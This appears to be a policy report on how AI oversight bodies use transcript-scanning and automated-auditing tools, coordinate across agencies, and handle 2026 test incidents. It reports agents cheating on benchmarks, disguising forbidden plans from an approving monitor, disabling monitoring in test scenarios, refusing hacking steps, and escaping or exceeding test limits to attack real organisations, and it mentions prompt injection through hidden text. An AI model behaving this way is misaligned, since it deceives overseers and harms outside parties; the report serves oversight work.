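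The agency that assigns auditors must itself be independent. The Great American AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require audits of the largest developers twice a year and have the US centre license the auditors. If the White House could direct the centre informally, it might also be able to influence who audits every large American AI company.

Establishing the centre in law would protect it from being abolished by a hostile administration, and the same law could contain the other safeguards. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked for a statutory framework for evaluating models, after what they called the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" restrictions on access, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Legislation is slow, though, and a detailed list of duties could become outdated before Congress changed it.

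Some members of Congress also want to move the centre out of NIST, or out of the Commerce Department altogether, because promoting economic growth can conflict with warning about a product. One precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress separated from the Transportation Department in 1975 so that it could criticise the department freely. But other departments have their own interests. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Pentagon wants to use their models. A separate agency would also have to pay for the lawyers, recruiters and buildings that NIST now provides. The centre has only about $10 million a year, so it would probably gain more from staying in NIST with a legal duty to publish.

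## AI tools in oversight work

An oversight body with about $10 million a year, like the US centre, cannot pay people to read everything its tests produce. In 2025 the centre built a tool that uses AI models to search its transcripts for cheating, and UK AISI and METR also use AI to read transcripts. Other tools write test scenarios, sort documents or attempt whole research projects. These tools save the most time when a person can check the result quickly.

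### The five steps of an evaluation

| Step | What ordinary software does | What AI models add | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tasks | Stores tasks in a format that others can reuse | Write variations on a scenario | Choose the risk and decide what would count as evidence of it |
| Running them | Sends tasks to the model, isolates it and records its actions | Play the people and tools that the model deals with | Set limits and repair faulty tests |
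| Reading transcripts | Finds error messages and set phrases | Flag and summarise passages | Read the flagged passages and a sample of the rest |
| Judging | Marks answers that have one correct form | Grade other answers against a written definition | Settle borderline cases and estimate the risk |
| Reporting | Produces tables and charts | Draft descriptions of the method | Write the conclusions and answer for them |

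UK AISI's Inspect, a free software framework, handles much of the routine engineering. A tester supplies the tasks, chooses a model and the tools it may use, and specifies how to score the answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and saves every run in the same format. It can also run an agent in an isolated environment, where testers can choose which internet addresses it may reach, as NIST notes.

Inspect's common format may be its most useful feature for a small institute, because the institute can run tests and analysis tools written elsewhere instead of paying its own engineers to rebuild them.

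Inspect can report that a model solved 12 tasks out of 40, but that figure alone does not show why the model failed the other 28. UK AISI increasingly analyses transcripts as well as pass rates, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025). UK AISI found that profiling what agents did helped it guard against problems that would undermine its claims about a model.

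### How a model learns to read transcripts

Staff from UK AISI, the US centre (CAISI), METR and other organisations wrote a guide to this work, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The guide uses "scanner" to mean any automated method of finding patterns in transcripts. Its examples run on Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI built with the software organisation Meridian Labs, according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

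The guide follows one problem from start to finish. Models had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string of text called a flag. The researchers read some of the failed attempts and found that agents had sometimes refused to take key steps, calling them too dangerous.

To find out how often models refused, the researchers searched the transcripts for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search missed many refusals because models phrase them differently. The researchers then defined four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and asked an AI model to assign each transcript to one of them.

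The scanner needed several rounds of correction. It sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so the researchers clarified its task. Some agents also gave up and claimed the exercise was impossible. The researchers decided to count this as an indirect refusal and rewrote their definition of refusal. A scanner cannot make that decision by itself, because the right choice depends on what the researchers want to measure.

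### Cheating in the US centre's tests

The US centre used its own transcript tool to look for agents that had cheated to get a good score. NIST reports that the centre found four cases on Cybench, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, in which the model solved an exercise by looking up the answer or a walkthrough online.

Another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, tests agents on repairing real faults in published software. In two of its 498 tasks, o3 downloaded a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. In five, o4-mini wrote code that passed the automatic checks without properly repairing the fault. On a third benchmark, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular weakness, but it flooded the server with random data instead.

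Successful cheating was rare, so it probably had little effect on most overall scores. Failed attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. An institute that looked only at scores would have missed these failed attempts.

The centre's developers started with deliberately oversensitive reviewers, because people could discard false alarms but might never discover a case the tool had missed. They ran several AI models on the same transcript and studied the cases where the models disagreed. The tool became more reliable when they also gave it the intended solution, since it could compare what the agent had done with what the task's author had expected.

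Some of the faults were in the tests. One of the centre's rules banned agents from looking up further details of a weakness, although a human expert would reasonably download the program's source code to inspect it. The centre rewrote the rule to allow this, and the clearer rules reduced false alarms. It also decided to run its coding tests without internet access and to limit it in its hacking tests.

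Transcripts reveal some flaws in a test better than others. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) identifies suitable targets for transcript analysis, including agents that see the correct answer and agents that list every possible answer in the hope of a match. Both behaviours are visible in the transcript. Transcripts can't reveal a loophole that no agent has used yet, so somebody still has to inspect the test itself.

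### Automated auditors

Petri, a free tool from Anthropic, automates more of the evaluation. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user in a conversation with the model being tested and simulates any files and tools the situation needs. Another, the judge, scores the conversation on 36 scales, including deception and self-preservation.

In one scenario, a hospital asks the tested model to review a patient's case. The files include a memo revealing that administrators will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the model can switch off the administrators' monitoring. The test is whether the model switches it off before recommending an expensive but effective treatment.

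Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an experiment that took the developers more than an afternoon to build from scratch and about 15 minutes to recreate with the tool. UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used an early version of the tool to do so. Its speed is especially valuable when testers have so little time.

Petri can also uncover behaviour that testers might not think to look for. When its developers ran 111 sample scenarios on 14 models, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. In follow-up experiments, models sometimes did this even when the employer was doing something harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

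The auditor's conversations are not entirely convincing. It used the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users do, and one scenario contained messages whose dates a newer model could recognise as old. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so its transcripts can look reassuring even if the judge reads them correctly. Some models also make poor auditors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often lost track of its role, and in about 10 per cent of conversations it mistook itself for the model under test.

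Bloom, also from Anthropic, starts from a behaviour the researcher has already chosen. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, explains that Petri identifies which behaviours a model shows, while Bloom shows how often they occur and in what situations. An institute could use Petri to search for problems and Bloom to measure the ones it finds.

### How often the tools agree with people

Before relying on a tool, an institute needs to know how often the tool's judgements match those of a careful human reader. The published figures measure different things.

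| Tool | Comparison | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal scanner in the joint guide | Matched a researcher's label in 99.0% of 400 transcripts | Performance on subtler behaviour |
| US centre's cheating reviewer | People checked every case of successful cheating that the centre reported | How many cases it missed |
| Petri's judge | Two scores by the same judge for one transcript typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 | Whether people would give the same scores |
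| Bloom's best judge | Correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts | Performance on a larger sample |

Inspect does not have a single figure, because its accuracy depends on the scoring method that the tester chooses.

The refusal scanner's result is impressive, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the correct labels. Dubois and colleagues also name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model produced the result. They recommend several human labellers for subjective qualities such as harmfulness, because people often disagree about such qualities.

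Petri's figure measures consistency, and a judge can be consistently wrong. Bloom's comparison, which Anthropic published with the tool in December 2025, is closer to what an institute needs, but 40 transcripts are too few to show how the judge handles rare behaviour. Accuracy on one kind of test may not carry over to another, so an institute would do better to label a few hundred of its own transcripts than to rely on any of these numbers.

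### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose an institute has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which (1 per cent) show misconduct. A screening model catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No misconduct | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Reading every transcript at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. Reading only the 590 that the model flagged would take about 148 hours, or less than four weeks, but the institute would miss five cases.

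Only 95 of the 590 flagged transcripts, about one in six, show real misconduct. If misconduct were ten times rarer, the model would still flag about 509 transcripts, and only nine or ten of them would show misconduct. An institute that treated every flag as a finding would therefore make mostly false accusations. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss flags too quickly.

The five missed cases are hard to find. If a reviewer spent another 125 hours on 500 of the unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the five would be about 24 per cent. It would take less work to insert transcripts with known misconduct before the screening and count how many the model catches. But people have to write or collect these examples, and the model may catch obvious ones more easily than real misconduct.

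Five misses would barely change an estimate of how often a model cheats. But if one of them contained the only sign that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, the institute would reach the wrong conclusion about the model's safety.

Fifteen minutes may also be optimistic. In the joint guide's example, each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes. A person would need about 12 hours to read a transcript a tenth of that length. Human reviewers can work much faster if the tool directs them to the right passage, so the US centre had its reviewer models return message numbers. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns a long transcript into an account of the agent's activities with links to the original text. Reviewers who follow only the links will miss anything the account leaves out.

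Investigators accept such risks because they have too little time to avoid them. Reading METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI at 15 minutes each would have taken 325 hours, but three people working eight-hour days for six days have only 144 hours in total.

Human review can become the bottleneck again if automated auditors let the institute produce more transcripts. With 100,000 transcripts instead of 10,000, the same screening model would leave reviewers with nearly 1,500 hours of reading. The institute would then have to hire more reviewers, run fewer tests, or flag fewer transcripts and miss more cases.

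### A regulator's casework

A regulator such as the EU AI Office also has to read what companies send it, and comparing those documents is probably the best first use of AI tools. If 30 companies each answered the Office's request about training data with 200 pages, one official would need 200 hours to read them all at two minutes a page. A model could place every company's answer to the same question side by side, with page numbers, so that officials could see which companies had avoided the question.

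The same method works for successive versions of a company's safety plan. A model can list every change, including a small edit that raises the threshold at which the company would delay a release. An official can check each item in seconds. Checking that nothing is missing is much harder, so a lawyer should still read the most important documents in full.

A model can group incident reports that describe the same event and put the most urgent first. The regulator should set it to mark too many reports as urgent rather than too few, because an hour spent on a trivial report does far less harm than a week's delay on a serious one. Tracking compliance mostly requires an ordinary database, which can flag a missed thirty-day deadline and makes fewer mistakes about dates than an AI model.

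Financial supervisors have used AI tools for years. The European Central Bank has one that scans the questionnaires of people nominated to run banks and highlights answers that may need attention. Another helps its supervisors search and compare documents. Both tools help officials find relevant passages, but the officials still make the decisions.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tested algorithms that look for suspicious filings. In 2017 Scott Bauguess, then its acting chief economist, said they were five times better than random at finding language in investment advisers' filings that could merit a referral to enforcement staff. That would help the SEC choose whom to examine, but it would not be enough to accuse anyone. If 2 per cent of filings deserved a referral, only about one in ten of the filings flagged by such a method would deserve one. Bauguess cautioned that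 many warning signs have innocent explanations and that expert staff have to examine them.

An AI regulator would struggle to copy the SEC's method. The SEC could train its algorithms on the results of many past examinations, and investment advisers fill in a standard form. The AI Office has hardly any past cases to learn from because its enforcement powers are so new, and companies describe their safety work in very different ways. Requiring companies to report incidents and test results on a standard form would help both software and human readers.

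Tools that write text can also invent sources. In June 2025, the Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects. The following month, CNN reported that some employees had found it citing studies that did not exist. The agency's commissioner replied that using it was optional. Such errors waste staff time in internal summaries, but an invented quotation in an order against an AI company could lose the regulator the case. A regulator should therefore require a link to the original document for every factual statement a model drafts.

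Companies may also learn to tailor their documents to the AI tools that summarise them. For example, a document can contain hidden text that instructs an AI model to describe it favourably, an attack known as prompt injection. Officials who read only the summary would miss the hidden text, which they might have noticed in the original.

### Can AI agents do safety research?

Oversight bodies also do research, for example to test whether a proposed safeguard works. Two experiments from the summer of 2026 suggest how much of this research AI agents could take over.

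Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the more encouraging result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Five agents worked on each problem. The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program, then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

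The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also improved the models' results on tests the agents had never seen, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to satisfy the scoring program. In a separate trial, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a behavioural audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full safety training.

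Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which probably benefited from luck.

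Agents and researchers differ less in total cost than in hourly cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the computers that train the models, while a researcher's full eight hours cost $1,200. Somebody also had to build and check the tests that guided the agents.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI model that approved their code. None of the winning methods involved cheating, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

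The other experiment gave agents questions without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. Researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. One of the questions came from UK AISI, whose researchers also helped to grade the answer.

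The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, but their judgement was much weaker. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, badly designed tests and presented the failures as findings. They used less than half of their budget for AI models. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing course. Both papers also broke the conference's page limit, and one human reviewer found the writing "dense and heavily hedged".

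Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. However, repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues gave the agents a clear target and quick feedback, while Kirgis and colleagues left them to decide what would count as a good answer. An institute could reasonably let agents search for a better safeguard against a known attack if it had several good tests of success. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests. Experienced people are still needed to decide which attacks matter and whether the evidence justifies a warning to ministers.

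Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that training AI agents on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the tested model what the experiment is about. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is a good reason for an institute to check automated research carefully even when it looks polished.

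### When the reviewer shares the model's mistakes

A screening model may overlook the same things as the model it is checking, especially if the same company trained both. When GPT-5 was the judge in Petri's tests, it rated several OpenAI models as better behaved than other judges did. Anthropic called the evidence for this bias slight, but an institute can easily guard against it by using a judge from a different company.

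A second judge model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the institute in the earlier example adds another model with the same error rates and reads every transcript that either one flags. If the two models' errors are independent, review takes about 266 hours instead of 148, and the expected number of missed cases falls from five to about 0.25. If they make the same errors, the second model finds nothing new. The overlap between real models' errors is probably in between, because developers train them on much of the same text.

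Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with research. If copies of one agent produce ten studies finding that a model is safe, all ten could rest on the same mistaken assumption. An official who counted them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident in the model's safety.

### Using the companies' own models

Dubois and colleagues advise using the most recent and capable models as scanners. Those models mostly come from the companies that the institutes oversee, so good technical practice makes the institutes more dependent on those companies.

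This dependence creates some practical problems. If a company changes or withdraws the model a scanner uses, the institute has to check the scanner again with the replacement. For example, any scanner that relied on public access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 would have stopped working when export controls made Anthropic withdraw them. Scanners also sometimes refuse to analyse dangerous material that an institute may need them to read.

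Confidentiality is another problem. If UK AISI tested an unreleased OpenAI model and used Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, to read the transcripts, it would be sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. OpenAI might reasonably object, and the institute might lose access to the company's next model.

An open-weight model on the institute's own computers solves both problems, because nobody can withdraw it and the transcripts stay on those computers. But the model may be less accurate, and the institute has to pay for the computers and for staff to run them. The institute could measure any loss of accuracy by testing several models on the same labelled transcripts. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner, built with Inspect Scout, that the researchers tried with one model from DeepSeek and two from Anthropic.

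The institute could sensibly use an open-weight model for secret transcripts and models from at least two companies for the rest. It should never rely on a company's model alone to evaluate that company's products. The institute should own the labelled transcripts so that it can change suppliers without starting again.

Auditing software can also come from a company under oversight. Anthropic developed Petri and says the tool has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, IT Brief New Zealand reported. This gives outsiders more reason to trust its future development, and they can already inspect and change the code. But an institute that used only Petri's standard scenarios would mostly repeat tests Anthropic had already run.

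### Which posts change

Suppose an institute tests twelve models a year and each test produces 10,000 transcripts. Reading them all would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 people working 44 weeks of 40 hours. With the screening model from the earlier example, the reading would take one person. No institute would have hired 17 people to read transcripts, so without the tool it would have read a small sample. The main benefit is therefore that the institute can examine far more of what models do, rather than reduce its staff.

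Tools could replace some posts. An institute that uses Inspect needs fewer engineers to write basic testing software. A regulator needs fewer assistants to sort incoming documents or copy answers into a table. Agents can also run routine experiments that a junior researcher might otherwise spend weeks on.

Other work grows, because people have to write the definitions that scanners use and label transcripts to check them. Labelling 400 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours, so doing this for twenty kinds of behaviour would occupy one person for more than a year. The institute can reuse the labels when it changes the underlying model, but it needs new ones for new kinds of test.

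AI tools will also increase the institute's need for virologists and hackers. A screening model can flag dozens of suspicious transcripts in an afternoon, and only these experts can tell whether the advice in them would work. The institute also needs engineers to run open-weight models securely, and senior researchers who can recognise a polished but worthless experiment. Institutes already struggle to recruit most of these people.

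Junior staff may lose a good way to learn the job. Someone who has read hundreds of transcripts knows what ordinary model behaviour looks like and is more likely to notice something odd. Institutes should therefore keep giving new staff whole transcripts to read, including ones that the software did not flag. This would also give the institute some of the human labels it needs to check its tools.

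## Running the institution: deadlines, overlapping duties and safe testing

AI tools can reduce the time needed to read transcripts, but they cannot postpone a model's release. An oversight body with enough staff, money and access may still finish its tests too late, duplicate another agency's work or let a model it is testing damage someone else's systems.

### How long a test takes and how long a model leads

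The earlier staffing example allowed three weeks to examine one model in five risk areas. Outside evaluators have sometimes had slightly longer before a release, but often less than a week. Irregular, a security company that tests unreleased models for AI developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

Findings about the leading model also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into an index of models' overall ability. The lead on that index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If testers start a three-week examination on the day such a model is released, their findings will describe the leading model for about four weeks after they finish.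 The American AI Security Act would allow reviews of up to 60 days with an extension, which is longer than the typical model stays on top.

The index is only a rough guide to an institute's workload. It measures general ability, and the 17 changes leave out every model that never reached the top, including some that an institute would need to test. Findings about an older model also remain useful while people still use that model.

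### When two releases coincide

In early April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Suppose the institute in the staffing example has just enough specialists for one model, with a group of four for each risk area. An examination takes them 15 working days, with three for checking the test environment, ten for running tests and reading transcripts, and two for writing up the results. Then two companies offer models on the same Monday, both due for release in 15 working days.

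If everyone splits their time equally, each model gets seven and a half days. The checks and the writing still take five days, leaving two and a half for testing, a quarter of the usual time. A team that normally makes sixty attempts at each task could make only fifteen. If a model succeeds once in twenty attempts on average, the chance of seeing no success rises from about 5 per cent to 46 per cent.

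| Choice | What the institute gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Split everyone's time equally | A rough result for both models in all five areas | Most repeat attempts, so it may miss rare abilities |
| Examine only one model | A sound result for that model | Any result for the other before its release |
| Let each group of specialists choose one model | A sound result in every area for one of the two | The other model in that area |
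| Split the time and skip the checks | More than twice as much testing as with an equal split | Confidence that the test is safe and the tasks work |

Letting each group choose which model to test is usually best, because the institute can then state exactly which tests it did not run on each model. But the groups would have to rely on the companies' own early results to choose, so a misleading result could lead them to the wrong model. Several testers had accidents in 2026 that better checks could have prevented. Skipping the checks is still tempting because nobody outside would notice.

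### The spring 2026 response to Mythos

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. It gave the model to about 40 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The US government had to improvise. The Institute for Progress reported that the White House hastily set up an interagency task force in the days after the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting.

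Access to Mythos was uneven. By 21 April the NSA was using it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The US centre was reportedly testing the model too. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, had no access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but CISA could not check this for itself.

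Other agencies asked whether they could use Mythos. The White House budget office emailed them that it was looking into the matter, but it planned no change in access policy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). In early May, Anthropic held its own briefings for the agencies' technology chiefs. Several chiefs were frustrated with the office of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, which they said had told them almost nothing. One person described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic, according to Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

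CISA received full access to Mythos Preview in June, about two months after the model launched, but the White House still had not set clear rules for using it, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

Staff cuts at CISA, which had lost more than a third of its workforce, may have contributed to the delay, but unclear authority was probably a bigger cause. Congress created the National Cyber Director's office in 2021 to coordinate this kind of response, but gave it few powers of its own. Frazier (2026) explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* that the office's influence depends on the president's confidence in the director. Bessent reportedly pressed for an executive order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. President Trump postponed the order hours before he was due to sign it on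 21 May, and neither Bessent nor Cairncross knew in advance. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access to new models from 90 days to 30.

It is unclear how much harm the delay did. One person familiar with the matter told Washington Technology that Mythos was no "magical silver bullet", because agencies would still have to confirm each flaw and decide how to respond. The person also said that Cairncross's office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. But for two months, CISA had to advise the companies that run essential services without having tried the model they were worried about.

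Britain had a simpler arrangement. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access through UK AISI. When one institute negotiates access and shares it, other agencies do not each have to approach the company. The US centre already had testing agreements with the main developers and might have done the same for other US agencies.

### Who is responsible now

| Body | Main task | Unresolved problem |
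|---|---|---|
| US centre | Tests models by agreement with companies | Its work on hacking overlaps with the NSA's |
| NSA | Helps to develop classified tests of hacking ability | It also uses the models it would assess |
| US Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds | Most federal cyber expertise is in other departments |
| CISA | Helps to defend civilian agencies and essential services | It depends on others for access to models |
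| National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | The office has few powers and about 85 staff |
| Super Intelligence Force | No clearly defined task yet | It may duplicate any of the others |
| UK AISI | Tests models and advises ministers and companies | It cannot order changes |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Advises organisations on cyber defence | It needs UK AISI's findings quickly |
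| UK National Agentic Security Unit | Will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents | Its powers over companies are unclear |

The American arrangement requires many handovers. Suppose the US centre finds that a new model can break into software that hospitals use. The NSA might compare the result with a classified threshold. The Treasury's clearinghouse would confirm the flaw and coordinate the repair, and CISA would warn the hospitals. Each agency needs someone cleared to receive the information, and someone has to decide what happens if the agencies disagree.

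The June order does not make clear who that person is. CSIS points out that the Treasury leads the clearinghouse while the National Cyber Director and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security only advise. The president's chief of staff also helps decide which models the early-access arrangement covers. In July the administration set up a group through which AI developers and providers of essential services could share flaws they found and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group should help with repairs, but it does not settle which agency judges a model.

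In November the White House said that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, ABC News reported. The force could be useful if it had the authority to settle disputes between agencies, but otherwise it would be another body for work to pass through.

Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk, which is roughly 270 times the US centre's $10 million. At least $5 million of CISA's money would be available for AI-assisted security tests and related work at civilian agencies. CISA can therefore afford to act on the centre's findings, but the centre may be too small to supply them in time.

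No American body in the table is clearly responsible for investigating accidents that AI agents cause. Lau and colleagues report that in November members of the House of Representatives founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of such incidents and advise Congress. Its members can call on their contacts in industry and intelligence, but a caucus cannot compel a company to hand over records.

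Britain's October Budget gave £40 million to the National Agentic Security Unit and £70 million to a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre that will help measure the country's exposure to attacks, according to Professional Security (2026). The new unit could fill a gap, because in July UK AISI had to investigate an accident in its own laboratory. Ministers should decide which of the three bodies takes charge in the first hour of an accident before the next one happens.

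### When tests reach outside systems

In the summer of 2026, models under evaluation repeatedly acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment before they attacked Hugging Face, whereas UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and Irregular had left a connection open by mistake. ComplexDiscovery rightly distinguishes between a model that escapes and one that goes beyond its task, because stronger containment would not have prevented the latter.

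UK AISI's accident happened between 25 and 28 July, while the institute was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the 19 unsanctioned actions. UK AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The instructions did not rule out actions against outsiders, and in some runs a mistake made the task look impossible within the rules.

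Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

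The problems with the tests Irregular arranged lasted longer. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems during these tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew that this was false. Irregular had also invented a company for one exercise without realising that its name matched a real website.

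| | UK AISI's tests | Irregular's tests of Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open on purpose | Open by mistake |
| Error in the instructions | No ban on acting against outsiders, and some tasks looked impossible | False statement that there was no internet, and no limits on where to search |
| Who found the problem | UK AISI's security team | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts |
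| Time before discovery | Up to three days | About three months for the earliest case |
| Public disclosure | 4 August, a week after discovery | 30 July, a week after the review began |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and at first found three incidents, involving six runs in all, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of transcripts after a test. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six runs. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, also in an evaluation that Irregular had built, and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

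The companies' accounts differ on how many test scenarios were involved. Irregular attributes the reported cases to a single scenario, which fits the incident with the invented company name, but Anthropic reported that its first three incidents came from three different scenarios. The common fault was the open connection. Because several developers used the same contractor, its mistake affected all of them.

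### What the testers changed

Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a better way to contain them, Semafor reported. It also plans to recheck invented names before each run, because someone can register a website under the same name after the first check.

UK AISI is tightening the network controls on its simulated networks, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute will monitor tests as they run and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

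Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked evaluators to follow several rules, set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- Run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close supervision.
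- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State the limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, but "you have no internet access" becomes false.
- Use a monitor that knows the limits of the exercise and can stop it.

The last rule addresses a problem Irregular describes. Ordinary security software raises alarms about hacking, but in a hacking test almost everything the model does looks suspicious, so the monitor has to distinguish targets that belong to the exercise from those that don't.

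These precautions are sensible but take time, and a tester with 48 hours may not finish them. Complete isolation can also make a test less realistic, so that it understates what an attacker could do with the model. UK AISI allows internet access when someone can justify it, which seems better than a permanent ban if the tester limits the sites a model can reach.

It would also be better if public institutes wrote the common rules, because a company that sets safety conditions for its own evaluators could use them to block an unwelcome test. UK AISI already has guidelines on isolating models, which other institutes could adapt.

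Outside review of these accidents depends heavily on METR. It had already investigated the Hugging Face attack, and UK AISI and Anthropic both planned to ask it to review their incidents. METR is a good choice, but several accidents in one summer could occupy a large share of its staff. Testing institutes could share this work by agreeing to investigate one another's accidents.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

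OpenAI's openness about its agents' attack brought quick benefits. It disclosed the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. By the following day Anthropic had found its first three incidents. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins and might never have learned of them if OpenAI had kept quiet.

Some details should stay secret, at least for a time. A description of an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. If an institute publishes its test questions, developers may train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will mean less. Victims also have a right to privacy. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back others to protect the organisations its models had entered.

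But secrecy also keeps information from the officials who need it, and a classified report helps only if the people who must act on it can read it. The Institute for Progress found that AI companies withhold from competitors much of what they know about their own models, and that policymakers receive infrequent, "sanitized" briefings.

An institute can avoid much of this conflict by treating different kinds of findings differently. It can usually publish which model it tested, for how long, in which risk areas and with what general result. It can describe a software flaw once the company has fixed it. It can keep test questions and detailed attack methods confidential for longer, while giving full access to partner institutes that have the necessary clearance.

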